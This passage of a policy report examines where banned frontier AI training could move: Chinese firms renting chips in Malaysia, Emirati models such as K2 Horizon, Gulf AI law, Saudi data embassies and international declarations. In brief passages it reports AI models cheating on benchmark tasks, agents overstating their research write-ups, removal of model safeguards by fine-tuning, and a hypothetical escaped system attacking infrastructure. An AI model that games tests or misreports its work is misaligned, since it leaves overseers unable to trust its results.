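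The bill has not yet cut off any access to chips abroad, but in November 2026 some Chinese companies asked operators about reserving Nvidia chips there. They feared that a scandal around Jensen Huang would help the bill through the Senate. Huang had reportedly had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company linked to Speedmatrix. Traders also began stockpiling restricted chips in China.

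### The guidance of 31 May 2026

Some Chinese companies would rather own chips abroad than rent them. BIS has required a licence for sales to their foreign subsidiaries since November 2023, but its decision not to enforce the diffusion rule left some exporters unsure whether that requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applies everywhere outside the United States.

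According to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026), lawyers saw the guidance as a clarification more than a new restriction. Beijing still criticised it. Under the guidance, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore could not buy B200s for Johor without a licence, and exporters could not rely on a customer's local registration. Crowell & Moring advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners, wherever those customers operated.

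ByteDance could still rent the same chips from Aolani, however, because the guidance was only about who received the hardware.

A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary had little chance of getting a licence. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for China itself, allowing case-by-case review of sales of H200s and weaker chips. But BIS kept a "presumption of denial" for Chinese companies in other countries, meaning it normally refuses them licences. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting an H200 for Shanghai than for its subsidiary in Johor. The new policy did not cover the B200, which scores more than twice as high on BIS's performance measure, so companies that wanted newer chips still had a reason to rent them.

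### The November rule and the end of free rental

The remote-access rule of November 2026 finally covered the rental itself. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that BIS released the rule on the day Trump left on a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping, and after press reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

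The rule's threshold is equivalent to about 330 B200 chips. ByteDance's 36,000 chips would be more than 100 times that threshold. A Chinese company that stayed just below it would need over 14 months to reach 10^25 operations, so the rule allows small experiments but not a serious attempt at a large model. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, points out that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

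The rule still leaves some ways for Chinese companies to train abroad. BIS will review applications for data centres that serve these companies on a case-by-case basis, which is more generous than its presumption against their own subsidiaries. The rule also exempts the software that recommends videos on TikTok, so ByteDance might use large clusters for that. Operators and inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody was training a language model on the same machines.

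The rule also makes it less clear that the earlier rentals were all legal. In it, BIS commented on the status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls those comments contestable. If BIS acted on them, some operators who thought their arrangements were lawful could face penalties.

### Malaysia between Washington and Beijing

Malaysia wanted investment and took it from both Chinese and American companies; it does not seem to have set out to help Chinese companies get round American controls. Cheap land, tax breaks and proximity to Singapore attracted ByteDance and the Chinese data-centre company GDS, while Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were also committing billions, according to Azmi's *‘Non-aligned’ sanctuary Malaysia reels in Chinese data centres despite geopolitical risks*. Experts were already warning that the dispute between the United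 States and China could upset this strategy.

Data centres and cloud computing made up about 35% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the United States was the largest foreign investor across all sectors, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China and Singapore contributed around 38 billion each. Losing either country's business would have hurt Malaysia, but the American investment was larger and the chips came only from American suppliers.

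Malaysia complied quickly with the November rule. The government was already working with Singapore and the United States to curb chip smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). On 18 November it said that data centres had to follow the American rules (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*).

About a week later, the US government put Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix, on its trade blacklist, citing a significant risk that they would divert chips. Megaspeed has denied diverting chips illegally. Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data-centre operators to be told not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. By 3 December DayOne, a large operator in Johor, had cut ties with Speedmatrix (Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's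 M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026)).

Lenders reacted before the rule appeared. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled by 13 November. Later that month, Bloomberg reported delays or extra reviews for four loans worth $7.8 billion to operators that serve Chinese companies, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). No lender was reported to have cancelled a loan.

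An anonymous source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of South-East Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen". Some of that capacity was speculative anyway, since operators had reserved electricity early to lock in the price. American cloud companies could gain from their rivals' trouble. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) says the exemption for American buyers may give these companies an advantage in Thailand, one of the five countries where exporters now need a licence.

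It is too early to say how much training will stop, because BIS could still license some of the largest existing operators before the February deadline.

### The argument for letting Chinese companies rent

Some people who support controls on chip sales think that renting out chips is safer than selling them. Lennart Heim and Janet Egan, who study the governance of computing power, have pointed out since 2023 that a cloud provider can monitor a customer's usage and cut off access, whereas a seller cannot recall a chip. On this view, a B200 chip in Johor is much better for the United States than a smuggled one in Shenzhen. American companies also earn money from the rentals, and Chinese developers who can rent Nvidia chips have less reason to help Huawei improve its own.

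The events of November 2026 partly support this argument. BIS could impose a 90-day deadline on existing rentals because the operators were within its reach and wanted to buy more chips. It has no similar leverage over chips already in China.

The main reply is that ByteDance can copy a trained model's weights to China even if the chips stay in Johor, and cutting off its account there would not then take the model away. The dangerous uses that BIS cites in the rule are possible wherever the chips are. The United States also made little use of the chance that rental offers to monitor training. It did not generally require foreign operators to report what their Chinese customers were training, and the known cases became public mainly through newspapers.

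Rental therefore gives the United States some influence over a company's future training but none over models it has already finished. A government trying to prevent one particular dangerous model can use that influence only if officials learn of the training run in time. BIS could require advance notice of large runs as a condition of the licences it grants under its new case-by-case reviews.

### How far the comparison holds

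The Malaysian case is good evidence that training can move quickly. Some Chinese companies were already renting computing power abroad before the United States tightened its export controls in April 2025. About seven months later, two of China's largest developers were reportedly training some of their most advanced models abroad. Malaysia didn't need a policy of attracting restricted work, because it had power, buildings and chips that operators could buy without a licence, and private companies arranged the training. Most of the engineers could stay in China, so a host may not need many skilled people of its own.

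It also shows that a host can be permissive for years and still give way within days once the United States insists. Malaysia did not meet the last of the six conditions for a haven, freedom from a foreign veto, but this hardly mattered until Washington used that veto.

An American company trying to escape a training ban would be in a different position from ByteDance and Alibaba, mainly because their renting was largely legal. The two Chinese companies could sign contracts, hire lawyers and work with well-known operators, whereas people who ran a project banned by the Sanders–Casar bill would risk prison. Lenders in Malaysia became nervous about lawful projects before BIS had published a rule, so they would be unlikely to finance a data centre for work that was a crime in the United States.

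Chip export controls also work differently from a training ban. The United States restricted the chips that Chinese companies could buy but had no power over what they trained in China. Access to better chips in Johor therefore solved most of their problem, and they could lawfully use the finished model at home. American developers already have the chips but would lack permission to train under a ban, so moving abroad would help only if the ban did not apply to them there.

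Chinese companies also had their government's support. Beijing wants a strong AI industry and had no reason to punish a company for bringing a model back from Malaysia. An American company that trained a banned model in Abu Dhabi would face opposition from its own government, which also decides whether Abu Dhabi gets more chips.

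## Whether the hosts' own developers could train frontier models

A host country might use its own laboratories for banned training instead of foreign developers. An Emirati research institute would not break any law at home, and a US ban would cover its staff only if Congress extended the ban to foreigners abroad. But the institute would still have to be able to train such a model. The strongest candidates are in Abu Dhabi, and their best model of 2026 is good but well behind the leading American and Chinese models.

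### K2 Horizon and the other Emirati models

Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is a graduate university in Abu Dhabi. Its Institute of Foundation Models dates from May 2025 and works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 3 September 2026 the institute released K2 Horizon, a family of six models that MBZUAI (2026) called the world's largest fully open models. Anyone can download a fully open model's training data, code and intermediate versions, as well as its finished weights.

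The biggest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. It uses only about 23.6 billion of them at a time, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes. The institute trained it from scratch on about 17.3 trillion tokens, counting the later stages, according to its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

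6 × 23.6 × 10^9 × 17.3 × 10^12 ≈ 2.45 × 10^24 operations

That is about a quarter of the 10^25 operations that would trigger the Sanders–Casar pause. The family's 32-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters for every token, so training it took nearly twice as many operations, about 4.7 × 10^24. All six models together took roughly 9 × 10^24.

The institute used Nvidia H200 chips, a slightly improved H100. It describes the cluster's chips, network and storage but not its location, so the training may not have taken place in the UAE. But chips were not the main limit on what the country could do. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the 35,000 GB300s that the US government authorised for G42 in 2025 could repeat the biggest model's training run in less than a day.

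The newest Emirati models, Jais 3, came out in November 2026. MBZUAI developed them with the American chip company Cerebras and with Inception42, which appears to be G42's model developer. They also range up to 375 billion parameters, but *Jais 3* (2026) reports that each one starts from the finished K2 Horizon model of the same size. Further training on Arabic then raised average scores on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points. An earlier generation, Jais 2, included a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch.

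The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, was the UAE's best-known developer in 2023, when its Falcon 180B was among the largest open models. It trained that model from scratch on chips rented from Amazon, using about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Its recent releases are much smaller and more specialised. In October 2026 it published a speech-recognition model and Falcon-Emirati. Alsuwaidi (2026), in *Falcon-Emirati*, presented the latter as a model for the country's dialect and culture, and the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad reported that it has 7 billion parameters.

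The UAE's largest published training runs have therefore hardly grown in three years, while frontier runs have grown perhaps a hundredfold by the estimates given earlier.

### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Malaysia

Saudi Arabia's main model is ALLaM. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Humain took it over from the government's data and AI authority and later merged with Saudi Aramco's AI arm. Most of the first ALLaM models, in 2024, were extensions of Meta's open Llama 2. In August 2025, Humain launched a chatbot running on a 34-billion-parameter version. Humain has not said how much computing it used to train that version, but even if it was trained on as many tokens as K2 Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model, it would have needed only about 5 × 10^24 operations. Humain could train much larger models once its Nvidia chips arrive.

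Qatar's equivalent is Fanar, developed at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha. *Jais 3* describes the current version, Fanar 2.0, as an adaptation of existing models to Arabic, with added support for images and software tools. Qai is mainly an infrastructure investor. In Malaysia, the conglomerate YTL launched a Malay-language model called ILMU in August 2025.

These projects mostly exist to serve languages and cultures that American and Chinese developers neglect. That is a sensible goal for a national laboratory. Adapting someone else's model is a cheap way to reach it, but gives the staff little practice in training a frontier model from scratch.

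### How K2 Horizon compares

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several tests of AI models into one index. K2 Horizon scored 47 on it at release, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.3 had just scored 62, and two Claude models were ahead of Muse Spark.

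The best Chinese open models also outscored K2 Horizon, but by a smaller margin. In August the programmer Willison (2026) noted scores of 53 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 52 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has only 27 billion parameters. K2 Horizon scored five points lower than Qwen 3.8 despite being about 14 times its size.

The institute's own comparison has K2 Horizon ahead of GLM-5.2 in one of these four tests and behind in the others:

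| Test | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 (open) | Best closed model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified: using software tools | 65.3% | 59.9% | 71.6% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: tasks at a computer's command line | 70.2% | 77.9% | 80.9% (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 32.0% | 41.1% | 41.3% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| CritPt: research-level physics | 8.6% | 20.9% | 22.9% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |

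K2 Horizon is weakest in physics and expert knowledge, which probably matter more for AI research than skill with office software. The table also leaves out two stronger closed models that were available at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released better models since.

### What chips do not provide

The team behind K2 Horizon was small. *K2-Horizon* lists about 75 core contributors and fewer than 100 people in total, of whom 18 worked on the methods and infrastructure for the main training stage. The leading American companies employ thousands. To produce a competent model, a host would therefore need several dozen people with unusual experience, but not a large workforce. The institute's offices in Silicon Valley and Paris suggest that it has to hire many of these people where they already live.

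The biggest model's training shows why experience matters. At one point the training error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. When engineers restarted from the last saved copy, the error jumped again at almost the same step. The run got past that point only after they went back about 3,500 steps. Roughly a thousand steps later it got stuck again, and it restarted more than 40 times before a second rollback, of about 500 steps, worked. Software handled the routine restarts, but people had to decide when to stop repeating them and how far to go back, and each such delay is expensive on a cluster that costs billions of dollars.

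Developers also have to choose the training data, and small experiments can mislead them. The institute compared three data mixtures and, by extrapolating from small models, predicted that the mixture that worked best at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst at 32 billion. A frontier company can afford to check such a prediction with a much larger test run, and can compare it with results from years of earlier runs. The predicted difference was only about two points on average, but a frontier model depends on hundreds of such choices.

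Most of those results are secret. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the data and techniques behind their models. The K2 Horizon team relied heavily on what Chinese developers had published. It took the dimensions of several of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3, followed DeepSeek's design for the largest one, and added some improvements of its own.

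High-quality text is also scarce, so the institute had AI models write about 10 trillion tokens of training data. It used Qwen3 and an open model from OpenAI for the mathematics data. The shortage is worse in Arabic. Natural Arabic text from the web and books made up only about 19% of the material for the main stage of Jais 3's extra training, and the developers used twice as much translated and AI-written text.

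K2 Horizon makes this easier for other hosts. A laboratory in Riyadh or Doha can now download the whole recipe, including the records of what went wrong, instead of rediscovering it. That would help the laboratory reach Abu Dhabi's level, but not the level of the companies that keep their methods secret.

### Starting from an open model

A host could save most of the cost of training by downloading the best open model and improving it. MBZUAI's *K2-V2* (2025) noted that developers were already turning open models into powerful, low-cost systems, some of which could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

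K2 Horizon's development shows how much the later stages of training can add. After the main training, the biggest model completed 37.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, raised this to 46.1%. The institute then trained the model on examples of how to do such tasks, and its score rose to 70.2%. That last stage used 330 billion tokens and took about 4.7 × 10^22 operations. The 500 GB300 chips ordered by the imaginary Abu Dhabi start-up in the earlier example could do it in about 30 hours.

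The examples came mainly from two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, so the largest improvement in this test came from imitating models that other developers had trained. A laboratory that works this way can catch up quickly but will find it much harder to get ahead of the models it imitates.

The starting point is also behind the frontier, though estimates of the gap vary. On a new version of its index in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were not yet available, scored 46, and the best models that anyone could download scored 32. Counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, the gap between the best closed and best open models was 12 points, compared with three on the previous version. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro have since been released, and Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind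 Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December.

Open models would be very useful to a haven because nobody can take them back. If the United States and China both stopped advanced training, their developers might stop publishing new weights, but a host could go on improving the copies it had. The drafters of a ban would have to decide whether the operations used to train the original model count towards the limit. If they don't, a developer could start from a very capable model and use fewer than 10^25 operations of its own.

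### Using AI agents as researchers

A host with many chips and few researchers might try to use AI agents for the research. Current agents can do much of the programming. Alexander reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2026 that AI already did most of the company's coding. In October Artificial Analysis found that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 63% of a set of scientific research tasks at the command line.

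Inventing a better way to train models is harder. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by asking two models to match a recent human training method that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

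Agents do better when the goal is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

A well-equipped host could use that strength to run thousands of small experiments at once and keep whatever improved the score, so chips would replace some of the researchers. It would still need people to choose the questions, notice when a score is misleading and decide what to try in a run that occupies the whole cluster for months. Scores need checking because models sometimes cheat. An audit of K2 Horizon's 500 successful Terminal-Bench attempts found cheating in 24. In one, the model had accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, so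 it found the task's solution on the internet.

The best agents also run on American companies' servers. If Congress banned a kind of training, those companies could close the accounts of a laboratory doing it abroad, and the law might require them to. Agents built on open models would keep working, but they are much weaker at research. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 34% of the scientific tasks in the October test, and the best open model at the time completed 13%.

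This shortcut is likely to improve faster than the others. Agents that could reliably invent training methods would remove much of the need for experienced staff, and a host that already had the chips would benefit most.

### How far behind the hosts are

In December 2026, Abu Dhabi's best independent effort was probably about a year behind the best public models in ability. This estimate is rough because Artificial Analysis changes its index too often for an exact comparison over time. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models. The gap in computing power is much wider, since K2 Horizon's biggest model took around a thousandth of what today's best models may have used. The other hosts are further behind, and all of them would do worse without the open models from China and the United States.

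More chips would narrow the gap, but not immediately. If the UAE gave MBZUAI 100,000 GB300s for 90 days, the institute could do a training run about 280 times as large as the one for its biggest model. Developers normally scale up in smaller steps because each step brings failures they have not seen before. The institute would probably need several intermediate runs and at least another year before it could use such a cluster well.

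Some restricted training does not require a frontier laboratory. A run that just crosses the 10^25 threshold would use about twice as much compute as the institute's 32-billion-parameter run, and the institute could probably do one now if it had the chips. Such a run would break the Sanders–Casar pause if the law applied there, but the resulting model would be less capable than models already on sale.

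The hosts' developers could also do research on self-improvement, at least on a small scale. A team of a few dozen people could have open models work on improving other open models, which Khanna's bill might forbid in the United States. The team would be less likely than a frontier company to make a breakthrough, but it would need only a modest cluster.

Training an open model further for a dangerous purpose, such as cyberattacks, would be even easier. *Jais 3* cites earlier research that even harmless extra training can weaken a model's safeguards. A developer could also remove them deliberately. A small group with a few hundred chips could do this in almost any country.

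No host has a developer that could make a serious attempt to build superintelligence today, so a host that wanted to try would have to attract a company already working at the frontier, along with enough of that company's staff.

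## What host governments permit and what they want

A frontier company that moved to the Gulf would face very few local legal restrictions. None of the four main hosts appears to limit the size of a training run or require tests for dangerous capabilities during one. Officials could still stop a large project at any time, so the company's prospects would depend less on the law than on what the government wanted from it.

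### The law on a large training run

The UAE has so far relied on strategies and voluntary principles, partly because it fears that binding rules would deter investors. It had no general AI law at the end of 2025 and appears not to have passed one since. The government's 2024 AI charter lists twelve principles, including safety and human oversight, but sets no penalties. The 2021 federal data-protection law would matter only if the training data contained personal information, and the cybercrime law of the same year would matter only if someone used the model to attack computers.

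Another Emirati law, Federal Decree-Law No. 25 of 2018 on projects of a future nature, could even help a developer. It allows the cabinet to grant temporary licences for projects that use AI or other new technology where no legislation exists yet, so the cabinet could approve an unusual training project with any conditions it chose. Semafor noted in 2024 that centralised power makes Emirati rules easy to adjust, but this also means the leadership could ban a project just as quickly.

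The UAE's free zones are less useful as havens than their reputation suggests. The two financial zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own civil and commercial laws and courts, and Dubai's has a 2023 rule on AI systems that process personal data. But federal criminal law applies in both, so a developer could not use them to escape a criminal ban. They are also districts of office towers, with no room for a gigawatt data centre.

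Saudi Arabia has been writing more AI rules. Its Council of Ministers declared 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", and regulators have since issued a Responsible AI Policy, a National AI Risk Management Framework and several drafts, according to *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) by the consultancy DGA Group. In September the kingdom promoted a unified risk framework (Elshaeri, 2026, *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*). The Saudi data and AI authority's 2023 ethics principles rule out systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people's safety or rights, but they are mainly about how organisations use AI. None of these documents is known to cap training.

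Qatar's main AI rules date from 2024, when its cybersecurity agency published guidelines on using AI securely and its central bank set binding requirements for financial firms. Malaysia's national guidelines on AI governance and ethics, also from 2024, are voluntary, and the government planned to bring an AI bill to parliament in 2026. For now, a developer in Johor would deal mostly with the state government, which examines data-centre proposals for their use of land, power and water. Federal trade officials control chip exports.

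A developer who set out to build a model for a purpose such as making chemical weapons could expect prosecution under general criminal law in any of these countries. But a developer whose general-purpose model turned out to be dangerous halfway through training would not clearly be breaking any of their laws.

### How Saudi Arabia's data embassies would work

Saudi Arabia is also considering a law that would allow foreign law to apply in some of its data centres. *A new framework for data embassies*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith, describes a data embassy as a data centre that is physically in one country but under the legal control of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017. Estonia uses it to keep copies of important government records in case an attack destroys the originals. Storing these copies takes far less computing power than training a model.

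The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, announced at Davos in January 2025 that the kingdom was working on rules for such centres. On 14 April its Communications, Space and Technology Commission published the draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The draft describes three types of hub:

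- A Private Hub is a data centre that a foreign government, the "guest country", operates alone, as DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains.
- An Extended Hub has a company as its operator, but the guest country's law applies inside.
- A Virtual Hub is a commercial data centre in which the customers' data and software come under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia has designated.

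A company could choose only the law of a country that the Saudi government had approved. For a Private or Extended Hub, the guest country would first have to sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia, and the operator of an Extended Hub would need its own agreement with the Saudi government. For a Virtual Hub, the Saudi cabinet would have to designate the foreign state. Foreign courts would then hear disputes about the data, and Saudi courts would help carry out their decisions. Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, a post by a data-centre contractor, lists the details of that help among the open questions.

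The law is still a draft. The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, and the law would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette. Introl expected publication in early 2026, but the draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). No later step appears to be public, and no country is known to have signed a hub agreement under the law.

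*Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, a note from another law firm, CMS, lists attracting investment as one of the draft's main aims. Computer Weekly reported that some analysts also thought embassy status would help the kingdom get restricted American chips. In May 2025, when the law was still far from finished, Nvidia announced a deal to ship 18,000 of its advanced chips to Saudi Arabia. The kingdom has since relied on direct deals with Washington, so it needs the law less for getting chips.

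### Whether an embassy would carry a ban or block one

Suppose an American company trains models at an Extended Hub near Neom, under an agreement between Washington and Riyadh, and Congress then passes the Sanders–Casar pause. American law would govern the hub, so a run of 10^25 operations could be as illegal there as in Texas. The agreement would also make it harder to argue that Congress meant the pause to apply only inside the United States.

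That result depends on how much American law the agreement brings in. The draft mostly covers data and digital services. O'Connell, in *KSA*, pointed out that "AI" appears only in the title and that the draft otherwise refers to "advanced technologies". An agreement limited to privacy and access to data would bring in rules on who may demand a customer's files, but probably not a criminal ban on training.

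The positions could also be reversed, with Saudi Arabia adopting a ban, perhaps because it joined a treaty, and the United States having none. The company could argue that American law governs the hub and allows the run. Saudi Arabia would then be housing training that it had promised other countries to prevent. It could threaten to end the hub agreement or cut off the electricity, but either step would undermine the guarantee it had offered every other tenant. A treaty would need a clause that applies its limits to all data centres on a member's soil, whatever law governs them.

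A developer trying to evade an American ban might use the law differently, by asking a third country with no AI rules to act as guest. Saudi Arabia and the third country would both have to agree and be willing to annoy Washington. For export control purposes, the chips would still be in Saudi Arabia, and American prosecutors could still pursue the company's staff and assets at home.

If the United States is the guest country, a data embassy is therefore more likely to extend an American ban than to help anyone evade it, though Introl saw no sign that the United States would become a preferred partner. A data embassy could also protect a tenant from a Saudi ban on training, but that has little value at present because Saudi Arabia has no such ban.

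### What a host would gain from banned training

The direct income would be modest. If a tenant rented the 100,000 GB300 chips of the earlier example for 90 days at $3 per chip per hour, a price assumed here for illustration, it would pay:

100,000 × 24 × 90 × $3 ≈ $650 million

That is just over 0.1% of the UAE's annual economic output, before the cost of the chips and the power. A permanent move by a leading AI company would be worth much more, since it would bring highly paid staff, suppliers and perhaps shares for the host's investment funds.

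Saudi Arabia is openly looking for such companies. The title of Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) lists the main attractions, which do not include an exemption from other countries' safety laws. The kingdom needs tenants to justify the 3 GW or more that Humain has promised. It would find it harder to turn one away than Abu Dhabi would, because American companies have already claimed the first gigawatt there.

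Prestige is also a motive. The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. At a technology conference in Riyadh in 2025, a Saudi speaker gave 2050 as a target date for building artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of what people can do. A government with such ambitions might want the world's most capable model to be built in its country.

Cryptocurrency is the best precedent for courting a lightly regulated industry. Semafor reported that many crypto companies left the United States because they could not tell which rules the Securities and Exchange Commission would apply to them, and that Dubai and Abu Dhabi welcomed the industry. The UAE has also set up zones where start-ups can test self-driving cars and medical technology under relaxed rules.

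The UAE left crypto unregulated only briefly before Dubai created a dedicated regulator in 2022. That March, the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, put the UAE on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. The government tightened its controls and got off the list in February 2024. It wanted both crypto business and the trust of foreign banks. Abu Dhabi would probably respond the same way to foreign pressure over AI training that major governments have outlawed, and sooner, because the United States can also withhold chips.

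### What a host would risk

The Gulf states depend on the United States for defence as well as chips. American forces use the air bases at Al Dhafra in the UAE and Al Udeid in Qatar. In October 2025 Trump signed an executive order treating an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States, though any president could revoke it. The Iranian strikes of 2026 showed how much the new data centres need that protection. According to Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* (2026), planning for geopolitical risk in the region had largely left out digital systems.

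A host that sheltered a banned American project would risk this relationship for one tenant. The Gulf governments might take that risk if the president privately opposed the ban or did not enforce it. They would be much less likely to defy a president who had personally asked them to stop the training run. Malaysia has no comparable defence guarantee to lose, but its exports and data centres depend heavily on American business.

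The danger of the training itself gives a host a weaker reason to refuse. A system that escaped human control in a Texas data centre could still attack power grids and desalination plants in the Gulf states, and Gulf cities could not manage for long without either. A host might therefore reason that it would share the danger wherever the training took place, but would earn the rent only if the training took place at home. Every possible host can reason this way, so they can all see the danger and still accept the work.

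Some risks fall more heavily on the country with the data centre. Local networks are the easiest first target for a misbehaving AI system, other governments would blame the host for an accident, and a state that feared the project might sabotage or bomb it. Abu Dhabi has already had to think about bomb-resistant halls because of Iran, and it would not want to give a stronger country a reason to attack the same site.

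### What the hosts have signed

Official statements give some idea of what host governments want. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal for stronger oversight. The foreign ministers of the UAE and Bahrain were among the original signatories. The appeal calls on companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold.

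The UAE thereby endorsed the idea of international verification, which a country planning to become a haven would have reason to avoid. The commitment is slight, however, because the text is not binding, it sets no limit on training, and testing before deployment would come too late for a system that became dangerous during training or internal use. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language report, lists 26 supporting countries by 25 September, with neither the United States nor China among them.

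A second text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers training more directly. In it, developers promise to build in ways of shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". It also mentions loss of control as a risk. Bahrain was the only Gulf state to sign on 9 November, though the UAE signed a separate French declaration that week on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

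OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration, and their promises are not limited to particular countries. OpenAI would be breaking its promise if it trained a model in Abu Dhabi without a way to shut it down, even though the Emirati government did not sign. G42 made no such promise. The declaration sets no penalties, so the signatories' main reason to comply is to protect their reputations.

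The third text, the San Francisco Declaration, belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Qatar and the UAE were its eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after a summit in June 2026, and that critics call it non-binding and unfocused.

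Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) presents it as part of the Trump administration's effort to reduce China's advantages in technology. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology, including software and know-how that a hostile country could exploit, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications.

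| Statement | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | Malaysia | Bahrain | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 (original list) | Signed | No | No | No | Signed | No |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | No | No | No | No | Signed | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | Signed | No | Signed | No | No | Signed |

Neither Pax Silica nor the San Francisco Declaration is known to contain any rule on the safety of training. Both aim to keep technology out of the wrong hands and supplies moving. A company that trained an uncontrollable system in a well-guarded data centre, on chips from trusted suppliers, would not violate either. In June, Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, said that "we view danger in a practical way", in terms of threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security, according to The National (2026).

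The declaration proposes five working groups, and two of them could affect a future ban. The group on security and resilience could take up the control of dangerous models. The group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" is more likely to argue against new restrictions. A third group, on "safe harbours", seems to be about secure supply-chain sites rather than havens for banned training. The signatories also want stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology. A future American government could ask Abu Dhabi for help on that basis if somebody stole a model, but it would be harder to do so if the model's own developer were training it there.

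Opinion in Abu Dhabi is at least open to common rules. Three days after the signing, The National's editorial *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) called a multinational approach to regulation essential. A member of the ruling family owns the newspaper's parent company, so the editorial is unlikely to have displeased the government.

### What a treaty would ask of a country that houses chips

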